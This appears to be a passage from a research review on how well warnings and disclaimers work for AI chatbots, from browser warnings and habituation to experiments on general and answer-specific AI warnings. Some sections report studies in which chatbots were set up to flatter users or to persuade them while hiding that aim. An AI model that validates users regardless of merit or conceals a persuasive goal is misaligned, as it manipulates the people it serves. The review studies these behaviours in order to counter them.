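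The last line subtracts the overlap between the two effects. Once people had an explanation, better timing did not make them feel more informed. Someone who has just pressed a camera button can guess why the app needs the camera, which is the same information an explanation gives.

This comparison suggests that even a well-timed AI warning has to explain the danger. A person who asks a chatbot about a pain in the groin already knows that the question is medical, but nothing at that moment shows them that the reply is wrong.

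The ratings also measured how informed people felt, and people may feel informed without having learned much. When Elbitar and colleagues asked participants what the explanations had said, 49% of the answers were correct and 45% were unrelated to the explanation. When asked who had written the explanations, 37% of participants named the phone's operating system instead of the app's developer. The explanations also covered only what the app would do with the permission, such as finding nearby bus stops, and not what could go wrong. Elbitar and colleagues conclude that asking in context mainly benefits developers, because more people agree. An AI company could similarly time a message to reassure users about an answer just when they might have checked it.

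### A number and a button

Almuhimedi and colleagues tested messages that told people how often their phone apps used personal data. They first recorded this use on 23 people's phones for a week. They then gave participants a permission manager, which let them block each app's access to particular data. In the last eight days of the study, participants also received one message a day. Each message gave the number of times apps had used their location, contacts, calendar or call log, and named three of the apps. One button opened the permission manager, and another left the settings unchanged.

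By the end of the second week, few participants were still opening the permission manager. Once the messages began, all but one participant used it again at least once. They opened it in response to 53 of the 125 messages, and 14 people then restricted at least one app within ten minutes. One man saw a count of 4,182 and said he felt as though his phone were following him. He deleted a weather app after learning how often it had checked his location.

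Each message arrived at a random time between 11am and 8pm, so these were not just-in-time warnings. One covered a participant's running app during a run, and she dismissed it before she could take it in. Another participant received hers at work and pressed "Keep sharing" because she had no time to deal with it. The log would have recorded her click as a decision to share her data.

The messages probably succeeded because they were specific and easy to act on. People were more likely to open the settings when the count was higher, and all eight participants the researchers interviewed said the count had caught their attention. But the study was small and had no comparison group, so it can't separate the effect of the number from that of the button. The label on Winters's screen was an instruction to check important information, with no number, no button and no link to anywhere he could check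 it.

### Warnings that block the way

A blocking warning stops people from continuing until they respond, while a passive warning lets them ignore it. *You've Been Warned* (Egelman, Cranor and Hong, 2008) compared the two in web browsers by sending 60 people simulated phishing emails, which imitate messages from real companies and link to fake websites that collect passwords. Nearly all participants (97%) fell for at least one of the emails. Of those who then saw a blocking warning, 79% heeded it. Only one participant heeded the passive warning, and the small experiment did not detect any benefit over having no warning.

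A blocking warning can protect people without informing them. In a 2007 message to a mailing list about web standards, Egelman described a participant who clicked an email link to a fake site, met a blocking warning and closed the window without reading it. She kept returning to the email and trying the link again, and gave up after five attempts. The warning had kept her from giving her details to the fake site, but she didn't know why she couldn't reach it.

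In everyday browsing, responses vary widely. Devdatta Akhawe and Adrienne Porter Felt analysed over 25 million warnings in the browsers Chrome and Firefox. Dark Reading's *Chrome Users More Likely To Ignore Security Warnings* gives their results:

| Warning | Continued in Chrome | Continued in Firefox |
|---|---|---|
| Malware or phishing | 25% | 10% |
| SSL (the browser can't verify a secure connection) | 70% | 33% |

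Most people in the records turned back from suspected malware and phishing sites, which contradicts the common belief that users ignore every security warning. Akhawe and Felt pointed out that this belief came mostly from laboratory studies, many of which tested warnings that browsers no longer used. But the records don't include people's reasons for clicking. Someone who continues past an SSL warning may know that the site belongs to their employer and is safe. The two browsers also differed in their users as well as their designs, so design may not explain the whole gap between them.

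Felt and another group of colleagues later tried and failed to write an SSL warning for Chrome that people would understand, as they reported in 2015. Experts advise keeping warnings brief, specific and free of technical language, but the researchers found that these aims conflicted. They had more success with what they call opinionated design, which uses visual cues to steer people towards the recommended choice. Their version raised the share of people who heeded the warning by nearly 30 percentage points, and Google adopted it in Chrome 37.

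Chrome's redesigned warning therefore made people safer without helping them understand the danger. *Revisiting the Design Agenda for Privacy Notices and Security Warnings* (2023), a review of the research, lists education and persuasion as separate goals. Persuasion alone can be enough for a browser warning, because almost everyone who reaches a phishing site should leave it. Chatbot users have to accept right answers and reject wrong ones, so they need some understanding of which answers are likely to be wrong.

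### What repetition does

In *Android Permissions*, three of the ten people who knew about the permissions list but didn't look at it said they used to look. Felt and colleagues suggest warning fatigue as a possible reason, since about 90% of apps showed such a list. One woman used to worry about apps that asked for her location, but gradually stopped worrying because so many asked for it.

Almuhimedi and colleagues sent each of their four messages twice, four days apart. People opened the permission manager in 23 of 41 cases (56%) the first time and 11 of 41 (27%) the second. Habituation may explain part of this drop, but by the second message some people had already changed their settings and had less left to fix. The counts in the second message were also usually lower, because it covered only the last four days while the first covered at least two weeks.

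Bonnie Anderson, Anthony Vance and colleagues have studied habituation by showing people the same security warnings repeatedly. In a brain-imaging experiment published in 2015, activity in the brain's visual processing areas fell sharply at the second viewing and kept falling after that. In 2018, they reported an experiment that combined brain imaging with eye tracking over a five-day working week. Attention to the warnings declined over the week, though it partly recovered between days.

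Someone who already knows what a warning says has little to gain from reading it again, so paying it less attention isn't necessarily a mistake. The danger is that they also stop acting on it. Anderson, Vance and colleagues tested for this in a three-week field experiment, in which people saw permission warnings as they installed apps on their own phones. Participants heeded the warnings less and less over time.

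The same researchers tested "polymorphic" warnings, which change their appearance each time they are shown. In the brain-imaging experiments, attention fell more slowly with these warnings than with standard ones. In the field experiment, people who saw the changing warnings were still heeding them more often after three weeks than people who saw the standard ones. An AI company could easily vary the appearance of the label under its chat box. That might get more people to look at it, but the label would still show regular users the same seven words each time.

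Another remedy is to show fewer warnings. According to CRN's *Google Chrome Users May Suffer From Attack Warning Fatigue*, Akhawe and Felt recommend limiting how many alerts people see. Egelman advised browser designers to reserve blocking warnings for when immediate danger was highly likely, and to make them look different from ordinary messages. Because people will still sometimes become habituated, he added, a warning about a serious risk should leave them safe if they dismiss it unread. A browser can do this by closing the page, but a line under a chat box can't, because the answer stays on the screen even if no one reads the line.

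### The cost of false alarms

A person may also ignore a warning because heeding it has rarely been worthwhile. Suppose a chatbot gives 10,000 answers, of which 100 would cause harm if the user followed them unchecked. Checking an answer takes three minutes, which costs $1 for someone who values their time at $20 an hour. It always reveals the error, and so avoids harm worth $50 on average. All these figures are invented. The average value of heeding a warning is then:

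share of warnings that are true × $50 − $1

This is positive only if more than 1 warning in 50 is true. The table compares a label on every answer with three warning systems that each catch 80 of the 100 harmful answers.

| Answers with a warning | True warnings | False alarms | Share that are true | Average value of heeding one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 harmful answers and 5% of the safe ones | 80 | 495 | 13.9% | $5.96 |
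| 80 harmful answers and 20% of the safe ones | 80 | 1,980 | 3.9% | $0.94 |
| 80 harmful answers and 50% of the safe ones | 80 | 4,950 | 1.6% | −$0.20 |
| Every answer | 100 | 9,900 | 1.0% | −$0.50 |

The label on every answer covers all the harmful ones, but it is the least worth heeding. Someone who always followed it would spend $100 checking 100 answers and avoid $50 of harm. On these figures, even a user who fully understood the label and always remembered it would be sensible to ignore it.

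The result changes when the stakes are higher. If a wrong answer could cause $10,000 of harm, checking would be worth an average of $100 − $1 = $99, even if only one warning in a hundred were true. The result also changes when errors are more common. In the study described in the first section, 16 of the 100 medical answers were flagged as potentially harmful by at least one physician. If all 16 were harmful, checking would be worth an average of 0.16 × $50 − $1 = $7 per answer.

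A user with a medical question should therefore take the label more seriously than one who wants help with a letter, but both see the same label. By the time people ask about a symptom, many will have had hundreds of satisfactory answers with that label underneath. They have learned to ignore it, which was reasonable for most of their earlier questions.

### Which conditions a permanent line meets

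Schaub (2019) classifies privacy notices by when they appear and whether they block the user. In this scheme, terms of service appear at set-up and afterwards on demand. The warning line under a chat box is a persistent, non-blocking notice. It is on the screen when the user takes a risk, but because it is always there, it can't signal that the risk has increased.

The table lists the conditions that seem to help a warning succeed, and compares them with a line like the one on Winters's screen.

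| Condition | Does a permanent line meet it? |
|---|---|
| The person can see it when making the choice | Yes, if they look |
| It interrupts them or otherwise gets their attention | No |
| It appears only when danger is fairly likely | No |
| It gives a specific danger or a fact about their own case | No, only that mistakes are possible |
| It offers an easy alternative | Partly: it advises checking, but not how |
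| It changes enough to slow habituation | No |
| It leaves people safe if they ignore it | No |

A permanent line still has advantages. New users may learn from it that the chatbot can be wrong, and it doesn't interrupt anyone, which matters in a product people may use dozens of times a day.

Companies can't meet all the other conditions by making the line more forceful. A pop-up that blocked every answer would get attention at first, but it would raise as many false alarms as the permanent line and take more of the user's time. People would soon learn to dismiss it, and they might then dismiss a blocking warning about a dangerous dose just as quickly. A company needs a way to choose which answers to interrupt, so that interruptions are rare enough for users to keep paying attention to them.

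## What general warnings do to trust in AI and reliance on it

A general warning, like the line under a chat box, can at most make users more careful with every answer. Whether that helps depends partly on how many answers are right.

Suppose a chatbot gives someone 100 answers, 80 right and 20 wrong, and the person accepts 90% of each kind. After reading a warning, they accept 80% of each.

| | Before the warning | After the warning | Difference |
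|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 72 | 64 | 8 lost |
| Wrong answers accepted | 18 | 16 | 2 avoided |

The warning reduced overreliance by two answers but increased underreliance by eight. As a result, the number of answers the person handled correctly fell from 74 (72 right answers accepted and 2 wrong ones rejected) to 68.

If a general warning lowers users' acceptance of a chatbot's answers from 90% to 80%, and the chatbot is right 80% of the time, their trust might look well calibrated. But if they still accept wrong answers as readily as right ones, the match doesn't help them judge any particular answer. Lower trust can also make calibration worse. If the chatbot were right 95% of the time, the same fall would take acceptance further from its true reliability. A warning that instead cut acceptance of wrong answers from 90% to 50%, and didn't affect acceptance of right ones,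 would prevent eight mistakes per 100 answers without making users reject more correct answers.

An across-the-board fall in acceptance can still be worthwhile when mistakes are expensive. In the example, it pays if a wrong answer does more than four times as much harm as a right answer does good:

right answers lost ÷ wrong answers avoided = 8 ÷ 2 = 4

For a chatbot that is right 95% of the time, the figure is 95 ÷ 5 = 19. A wrong drug dose could easily be harmful enough to pass either threshold, but a wrong film recommendation would not. People also lose less if they check the answers they doubt instead of discarding them, because checking takes some time but lets them keep the right answers.

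### Experiments that counted both kinds of mistake

Researchers testing whether a warning improves people's judgement have to measure its effect on right answers as well as wrong ones. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) did this with 400 American online workers. Each participant answered two difficult reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, and estimated how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in two photographed jars. They first answered alone, then saw advice written by OpenAI's GPT-4o and answered again. The researchers prepared good and bad advice and chose at random which to show. Correct answers earned a small bonus.

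A control group saw GPT-4o's advice unchanged. A second group saw the same advice followed by a disclaimer that began "Remember to verify this information and adapt it to your specific problem". The third group saw uncertainty highlighting, which coloured words red if GPT-4o had given them a probability below about 37%, and pink if the probability was between about 37% and 61%. The fourth group got an implicit answer, so participants had to work out the AI's recommendation themselves. For the LSAT questions, this was an argument for one option that never named it, and for the jars it was a calculation without the last step.

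Bo and colleagues looked only at cases where the advice differed from the participant's first answer. Their main measure was a ratio:

appropriate reliance = share of good advice followed ÷ share of bad advice followed

A ratio of 1 means people follow good and bad advice equally often. The person in the 100-answer example scores 0.9 ÷ 0.9 = 1 before the warning and 0.8 ÷ 0.8 = 1 after it.

On the LSAT questions, the disclaimer raised this ratio significantly. People who saw it followed less bad advice and more good advice. The highlighting and the implicit answers also made people follow less bad advice, but those groups seemed to follow less good advice too, and neither group's ratio was clearly better than the control group's.

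None of the three changes improved the ratio in the jar task, where Bo and colleagues measured how far people moved towards the advice. Someone who guesses 300, sees a suggestion of 500 and settles on 400 has moved halfway. People who saw the disclaimer moved less than the control group, but they were no better at telling good suggestions from bad ones. Implicit answers helped people resist bad suggestions, but also led them to ignore more good ones if any movement counts as reliance. Highlighting led fewer people to adopt good suggestions in full.

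The LSAT result is encouraging for disclaimers, but it is one success among six comparisons (three changes on two tasks). If none of the changes had a real effect and the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one such result would still be about 26%. The disclaimer also made little practical difference, and no group's final accuracy differed significantly from the control group's. Participants got 36% of the LSAT questions right alone and 46% with advice. They would have reached 62% if they had always sided with whichever was right, themselves or the AI.

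The more specialised designs also had drawbacks. People took much longer to process implicit answers, and highlighting lowered their opinion of the advice. In some conditions, people's confidence rose more after a wrong decision about whether to follow the AI than after a right one.

### When people can see the mistake

*Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) provides the best evidence that a general warning can work. In its three experiments, participants played doctors and sorted pictures of tissue samples into healthy and diseased, depending on whether most cells were dark or light. A simulated AI suggested an answer for each of 60 samples. It was right on 50 and wrong on the other 10, which all had the same narrow majority of one colour.

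In the first experiment, 175 students were told either that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, that 80% were correct, or nothing about its accuracy. The second and third experiments, with 198 and 243 people recruited online, used a general warning that AI systems "are not infallible" and can make biased or mistaken recommendations. The table shows the share of the 10 misleading samples that people got wrong while the AI was advising them.

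| Experiment | Warning | Warned | Not warned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "20% of the recommendations made by the AI are wrong" | 13% | 29% |
| 1 | "80% of the recommendations made by the AI are correct" | 20% | 29% |
| 2 | General warning | 17% | 30% |
| 3 | General warning | 32% | 35% |

In the first two experiments, the warned groups did about as well as the others on the samples where the AI was right. They had become more selective, unlike the person in the 100-answer example. Vicente and Matute conclude that stating the error rate works better than stating the accuracy rate. The group told about the 20% error rate did do better on average than the group told the accuracy rate, but the difference was not statistically significant. Only the error-rate group did significantly better than the uninformed group, and only in the second half of the assisted samples.

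The task probably explains much of this success. Participants had passed a practice round and could see the cells, so a warned person who looked again could usually spot the mistake. In the third experiment, another group sorted the samples without any AI and got only 4% of the misleading ones wrong. People who had an AI adviser and were warned about it made eight times as many errors on those samples.

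Knowing roughly how often the AI was wrong was not enough to make people check its suggestions. At the end of the first experiment, Vicente and Matute asked participants to estimate the AI's error rate. The uninformed group's estimate of 22% was the closest to the true rate of 16.7%, yet that group had followed the most wrong suggestions.

The researchers then switched the AI off and had everyone continue alone. In the third experiment, people who had worked with the AI without a warning misclassified 24% of the samples it had been wrong about, compared with 15% of those who had read the warning and 6% of those who had never had the AI's help. Only the unwarned group did significantly worse than the people who had worked alone throughout. Vicente and Matute take this as evidence that the warning protected people from learning the AI's mistakes. The figures fit that reading, but the researchers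 do not report a significant difference between the warned and unwarned groups.

An experiment with real coursework produced a similar but less certain result. Bo, Kumar and colleagues, in *Disclosures & Disclaimers*, gave 199 computer science students in Canada a tutor based on GPT-4 for a bonus assignment in spring 2024. For about half of the students, the researchers instructed the tutor to end every reply with a reminder of its limits, and the wording varied.

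Students answered the first question alone and then revised their answer with the tutor's help. The question was hard and the tutor often misled them, so their average score fell by 0.10 out of 1, while their confidence rose by almost a point on a seven-point scale. Scores fell by 0.05 among students who saw the disclaimers and by 0.14 among those who did not. If the disclaimers had no effect, a difference this large would arise by chance about 6% of the time, which just misses the usual 5% standard. Students who saw the disclaimers also wrote longer messages, averaging 26 words compared with 22, perhaps because they were explaining their own reasoning to the tutor.

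The tutor gave so much bad advice on this question that almost any reduction in reliance would have helped. The experiment can't show what the disclaimers would have done to students with a good tutor. Some students also disliked being responsible for checking. One wanted a guarantee that any mistakes learned from the tutor would count against the tutor in an exam.

### Trust without a test of reliance

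Other researchers have asked people what they think of a chatbot after a warning, without testing their decisions. Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, tested a much fuller warning than any chatbot displays. All 500 American participants viewed the same five scripted health conversations with a chatbot, on subjects ranging from diabetes to loneliness. Of these, 116 saw only the usual warning at the bottom of the screen, "AI can make mistakes".

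The other 384 first had to go through a series of cards. Each card named and briefly explained a risk, showed a chatbot conversation in which it arose and described what was wrong with the reply. Participants had to wait five seconds before moving on, rate the card's importance and say whether they had already known about the risk. Some participants saw cards about the risks of AI in general, and others saw cards about the risks of using it for health. Half of the versions also explained why these systems go wrong, for example by describing how they generate text from probabilities.

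Average trust in AI for health information was 3.13 on a five-point scale among people who saw only the standard line and 2.73 among those who read cards. The health cards lowered trust more than the general ones. Explaining the causes of the risks had no clear additional effect.

Zhou and colleagues had also expected the cards to make people more confident about deciding when to rely on AI. Confidence was 3.97 with the standard line and 3.85 with the cards, a difference small enough to be chance. After reading the cards, many participants wrote that they would be careful and verify important information but rarely said what they would verify or how, and one concluded that "AI can not be trusted".

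Lower confidence would have been reasonable for some participants. Among people who saw only the standard line, those who did worst on two test questions about AI trusted it most and felt surest about when to use it. The cards lowered trust most among the lowest scorers, bringing it closer to that of people who knew more. Zhou and colleagues call this a correction, which is plausible because people who don't know how AI works have less reason to trust it so much. But they did not measure reliance, so it is unclear whether the cards would have helped participants reject bad answers or only made them doubt good ones.

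The comparison is also a limited guide to what companies should do. Every participant saw some kind of warning, so the experiment doesn't show whether "AI can make mistakes" is better than nothing. People in the card groups had to read the cards as part of a paid study session. If a company put the same cards behind a link, users would open them about as often as they open the terms of service.

*AI talking science*, by Greussing, Hendriks and colleagues, tested the usual kind of short disclaimer. In October 2023, 508 German adults read a conversation in which a fictional chatbot answered questions about nanoparticles in sunscreen. Half of them first saw a disclaimer saying that the chatbot's data sources were unknown and that its information might be poor. The disclaimer had no significant effect on how trustworthy people found the chatbot or how credible they found its information. Their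 existing attitude towards chatbots mattered far more.

Many participants may have missed the disclaimer, since 55% failed a check on what the study had told them about the chatbot's sources. But the result was much the same when Greussing and colleagues excluded those people. The result also isn't a failure of calibration, because everything the chatbot had written was correct. If the disclaimer had made people disbelieve it, they would have been worse informed about sunscreen.

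Yu, Chen and colleagues got a more positive result from 200 Chinese adults aged 60 and over in *Effects of a Safety User Interface Bundle on Verification Intentions*. Participants looked at screenshots of a chatbot answering one question about travel or services and another about sleep and tiredness. For half the participants, the screenshots also included source labels and a short panel saying that the answer might be incomplete or unsuitable for them and advising them to check authoritative sources or ask a professional.

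The additions raised people's stated intention to check the answer from 4.41 to 4.72 on a seven-point scale. Their intention to rely on it hardly changed (5.03 without the additions, 4.97 with them). Participants could also expand a "source information" panel after each scenario. Of those who saw the additions, 42% did so at least once, compared with 27% of the others. That difference was not quite statistically significant, and opening a panel takes much less effort than phoning a clinic.

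Yu and colleagues also report better "trust calibration", but their index only subtracts people's intention to verify from their intention to rely. It improves whenever people say they will check more, whether the answer is right or wrong. The person in the 100-answer example could score better after the warning despite making six more mistakes. The source labels, which had names such as "authoritative source A", did not lead to real sources. On an actual chatbot, labels like these could reassure people without good reason.

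### Warnings about flattery and persuasion

An AI system can also influence people without stating anything false, for instance by agreeing with them too readily, which researchers call sycophancy. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, asked 2,610 people to discuss a real conflict in their lives with a chatbot. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to treat whatever the user had done as reasonable and justified.

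Some participants saw no label. Others saw a banner above the chat that said only that the chatbot was AI and not human. A third group's banner said that the chatbot was AI and warned, "It may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong." A fourth group's banner added that this behavior has been shown to harm people's relationships and well-being.

Both warnings about agreement made people trust the chatbot less, see it as less objective and feel less inclined to use it again. They did not significantly change how right people believed they had been, or how willing they were to apologise or make amends. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that such labels may give "a false sense of protection", since people think less of the chatbot but still accept its view of the argument.

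The paper's title suggests a sharper contrast than the results show. The researchers express each effect as a fraction of the typical spread in people's answers, and by convention 0.2 counts as small. The most detailed warning lowered trust in the chatbot's performance by 0.11 and people's belief that they had been in the right by 0.09. These effects are nearly the same size, though only the first was statistically significant. The margin of error for the second includes a reduction of up to 0.20, so the warning may have helped slightly. The evidence that it failed is stronger for making amends, where the estimated effect was almost exactly zero.

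*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) tested a different kind of disclosure, a card quoting the chatbot's instructions, in political persuasion. In the study, 1,500 British adults talked to a chatbot that argued for one side of a policy issue. Its instructions were to persuade them with facts and evidence and to keep that aim hidden. Participants who saw no notice moved 12.6 points towards the chatbot's position on a 100-point scale, while those who first saw the card moved half as far, 6.3 points. Those who saw the card also argued back more and rated the conversation as more manipulative.

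People learned from the card what this chatbot was trying to do to them, whereas a general warning that AI can make mistakes repeats something most people have already heard. Even so, halving the chatbot's influence didn't necessarily improve people's judgement. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr did not test whether people discounted its weak arguments more than its strong ones. People who saw the card may also have rejected any facts that were true and useful.

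### Why the results conflict

According to the review *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026), general warnings are among the easiest measures for an organisation to adopt but have the weakest and most mixed effects. The review distinguishes between being sceptical of an answer, checking it and relying on it. Most researchers measure only reliance and assume that a change in it came from scepticism or checking.

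Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu ran the most direct test of the standard label that the review describes. In their randomised trial, medical students used ChatGPT to help diagnose cases, with or without the warning that "ChatGPT can make mistakes". According to Blanchard and colleagues, the warning did not change how far the students followed ChatGPT's advice. The review also cites work by Spearing and others in which a warning about AI as a source made people more sceptical of AI in general but did not significantly reduce the influence of particular false claims.

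That verdict rests on few experiments. Only three of the 18 studies in Blanchard and colleagues' table tested a general warning or disclaimer. One is the LSAT and jar experiment, which they describe as the most direct evidence that warnings change awareness more readily than behaviour. That description is odd, because the disclaimer improved behaviour on the LSAT questions. The review does not include the tissue-sample experiments or the classroom tutor, which make the record look more mixed and slightly more favourable.

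The table sets the experiments side by side.

| Experiment | Where the warning appeared | Could people check the answer? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicente and Matute | On a separate screen before the task | Easily, by looking at the cells | Less wrong advice followed in two of three experiments |
| Bo and colleagues, LSAT | At the end of the advice | With effort, by rereading the question | Better choice of which advice to follow |
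| Bo and colleagues, jars | At the end of the advice | Hardly | Less movement towards advice, no better choice |
| Bo, Kumar and colleagues | At the end of every reply | With effort, from course material | Smaller fall in scores, just short of significant |
| Kıyak and colleagues | Standard ChatGPT warning | Partly, from medical training | No change in advice followed |
| Greussing and colleagues | Before a conversation people only read | Not during the study | No significant change in trust or credibility |
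| Yu and colleagues | Under the answer in a screenshot | Not during the study | More intention to check, no clear change in intention to rely |
| Zhou and colleagues | On compulsory cards | Not tested | Lower trust, no more confidence |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | In a banner throughout the chat | No, the subject was their own conduct | Lower trust, little or no change in influence |

Whether a general warning helps seems to depend mostly on whether the task lets people check the AI's answer on the spot. People could look at the cells again or reread an LSAT question, but they couldn't count the beans hidden in the middle of a jar. The medical students don't fit this pattern well, since they had some training to draw on. Perhaps the cases were too hard for them, or they had seen the label so often in ordinary use that they no longer noticed it.

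Wording also matters, but not consistently. Specific information about health risks lowered trust more than general information did, and a card quoting the chatbot's instructions halved the chatbot's influence. Blanchard and colleagues report that descriptions of where an AI system tends to fail helped people find its errors across three kinds of task. But wording can't explain why the same general warning worked in the second tissue-sample experiment and hardly at all in the third. The size of the effect may vary a good deal from one group of people to the next.

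The experiments also differ in how easy the warning was to miss. Participants saw the warning on a separate screen before sorting the samples, and they had to deal with every risk card before continuing. More than half of the sunscreen participants failed a simple check on the information about sources. But the unchanged results for the attentive participants suggest that noticing a warning isn't enough.

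Finally, people's ratings of an AI system are easier to change than their decisions. Someone who has just read several cards about the dangers of AI will probably report less trust in it, partly because researchers seem to want that answer. By contrast, students who saw the classroom tutor's disclaimers reported no less trust in it than other students did, but they seem to have followed less of its bad advice. A company that measured only trust would have concluded that the risk cards worked and the tutor's disclaimers did not, and it could have been wrong about both.

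The label under a chat box often accompanies answers that the user can't check. Winters could not examine a blood clot the way the participants examined cells. He would have had to see a doctor, and ChatGPT's answer made that seem unnecessary. The participants also saw their warnings for only a few minutes or during one assignment, so the results don't show whether people start to ignore a warning they see repeatedly.

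### Reminders that a chatbot is not human

Some legislators want chatbots to keep reminding people that they are talking to a machine. The main concern is emotional dependence, especially on companion chatbots, which companies design to act as friends or partners. The reminder is a general notice, like the line saying that AI can make mistakes. It can work by telling people something they didn't know or by making them think about something they have put out of their minds.

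Labelling a chatbot's messages as AI-generated made little difference to how far they persuaded people in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment. One group saw a prominent label before the chat and a banner throughout it. Almost everyone in that group (97.8%) remembered the label afterwards, but they moved 13.1 points towards the chatbot's position, compared with 12.6 points for people who saw no notice. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr could rule out all but a small effect in either direction. The label could have told few people anything new, because 98% to 99% of every group, including those who saw no label, said they had been talking to an AI chatbot. Almost 30% of the unlabelled group remembered a label that had not been there.

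Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who study technology and health, argue that repeatedly reminding users that a chatbot is not human could do harm. People who seek out a companion chatbot generally know this already, so the reminder corrects no mistake. It may only remind isolated users that their one source of support is not a person, and leave them feeling more alone. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo also point out that people confide in chatbots partly because a machine won't judge them or gossip about them. Reminding users that they are talking to a machine could therefore encourage them to confide more and become more attached, which is the opposite of what legislators intend.

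The evidence for this argument is mostly indirect. It comes from research on why people become attached to chatbots, not from trials that gave lonely people reminders and recorded how they felt. A 2024 experiment by Yin, Jia and Wakslak lends the argument some support. It found that messages written by AI could make people feel heard, but that people who knew an AI had written them felt less heard than people who believed a human had. Someone who uses a companion chatbot already knows it is an AI before getting a reminder, so this loss may have happened long before.

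The best available reply comes from the experiment on personal conflicts, where one group talked to the chatbot under a permanent banner reading "This chatbot is AI, not human". They felt as understood, validated and cared for as people who saw no banner, trusted the chatbot as much, and were as likely to want to use it again. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr likewise found that their AI label made no meaningful difference to how warmly people felt towards the chatbot. If a reminder made ordinary users feel rejected, these measures should have shown it.

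Both groups of researchers studied members of the public who talked to an unfamiliar chatbot once, not the people Laestadius and Campos-Castillo are worried about. A banner that stays in place is also easier to ignore than a message that interrupts an intimate conversation every few hours. A reminder that neither harms nor helps most people could still hurt a small number badly, and it could help a few, such as a child or someone in a mental health crisis who has begun to believe that the chatbot is a person.

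For most adults, though, the findings give little reason to expect that just telling them a chatbot is not human will help. It would make more sense to test messages that suggest an action to isolated users, such as taking a break or contacting a particular person. Suggesting that Winters tell his wife, a nurse, about his symptoms would have helped him more than reminding him that ChatGPT is software.

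## What warnings about a particular answer do

A general warning leaves users to work out which answers to check. An answer-specific warning, which marks a particular answer or part of it as uncertain, could spare them that work. If ChatGPT's reply about Winters's groin had carried one, he would have seen it when he needed it. Getting people to see a warning inside an answer is therefore easier than placing it on the right answers and getting people to act on it.

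Researchers have tested several kinds of signal, which differ in what someone has to know before showing them.

| Method | What the user sees | What the system or its developers must know |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty wording | "I'm not sure, but..." | How likely the answer is to be wrong |
| Confidence label or score | "Low confidence" or "30%" | How likely the answer is to be wrong |
| Highlighting | Colour on the doubtful words | Which parts are likely to be wrong |
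| Sources | Links or extracts beside the claims | Where the supporting evidence is |
| Failure description | A note that the system often gets this kind of question wrong | Where the system failed in testing |
| Thinking prompt | A pause, or a request to answer first | Nothing about this answer |

### What a system can know about its own errors

Developers have no list of a chatbot's mistakes, so they have to estimate the chance that a given answer is wrong. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) describes three ways to do this. Developers can use the probabilities that the model assigned to its words, ask the model to rate its own confidence, or ask it the same question several times and check how much the answers agree. None of these methods will detect an error that the model makes confidently every time.

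A useful confidence estimate also has to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones. If wrong answers get high scores as often as right ones do, then however the warnings are worded or coloured, those based on the system's own estimate won't single out the wrong answers.

Even a good estimate may never reach the user. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared models' internal confidence in their answers with the confidence that 301 people had in those answers. For multiple-choice questions, internal confidence was the probability that GPT-3.5 or Google's PaLM 2 gave to its chosen option. For trivia questions, it was the probability that a version of GPT-4o gave to "true" when asked whether its own answer was true. Participants saw only the question and the model's explanation, and estimated the chance that the answer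 was right.

With ordinary explanations, people overestimated the models' accuracy and were worse than the models' internal scores at telling right answers from wrong ones. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. Both problems shrank when the explanation opened with wording that matched the model's confidence. These models are now several generations old, so their accuracy is a poor guide to that of today's products. But the experiment shows that a system can have a usable measure of its own uncertainty that its users never see.

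A model can also decline to answer when it is unsure. The AA-Omniscience test, run by Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, measures how often a model guesses instead of declining on questions it can't answer correctly. The firm calls this the model's "hallucination rate".

This differs from the share of a model's answers that are wrong, as the table shows with invented figures for two models, each asked 1,000 questions.

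| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 800 | 400 |
| Questions it can't answer correctly | 200 | 600 |
| Guessing rate | 50% | 10% |
| Wrong answers | 100 | 60 |
| Questions declined | 100 | 540 |
| Wrong answers as a share of answers given | 100 ÷ 900 = 11.1% | 60 ÷ 460 = 13.0% |

Model A guesses far more often, but its answers are slightly less likely to be wrong. The rate also doesn't count the questions a model declined but could have answered correctly, so a model that declined every question would score 0%.

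The guessing rate matters here because declining to answer is the clearest answer-specific warning a chatbot can give. But the rate doesn't separate two reasons a model may guess. The model may answer despite a signal of doubt, which a company can address by changing how the model responds. Or nothing may distinguish the error from the model's correct answers, in which case the company has no sign of doubt to show the user.

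### Saying "I'm not sure"

*I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known test of uncertainty wording. In September 2023, 404 Americans answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions, using any resources they liked. Three of the four groups also saw answers that the researchers had taken from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing that July, four of them right and four wrong. One group saw the answers without hedges. For the other two, half of the answers, chosen at random, opened with a hedge, which was in the first person for one group and impersonal for the other. The fourth group got no AI answers.

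| What participants saw | Gave the same answer as the AI | Answered correctly | Wish to use the system (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% | 3.25 |
| "I'm not sure, but..." on half the answers | 74.8% | 72.8% | 2.91 |
| "It's not clear, but..." on half the answers | 77.6% | 67.9% | 3.36 |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% | — |

First-person hedges made people agree with the AI less often and answer correctly more often. Impersonal hedges had similar but smaller effects, which were not statistically significant. People with no AI did best, which is unsurprising given that the AI was wrong half the time.

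Because the researchers placed the hedges at random, a hedge gave no information about whether the answer was wrong. The hedges seem to have helped by leading people to check other sources. Participants in the first-person group reported searching the internet themselves for 34% of the hedged answers and 23% of the unhedged ones. Half of the answers were wrong, so the extra doubt was often useful.

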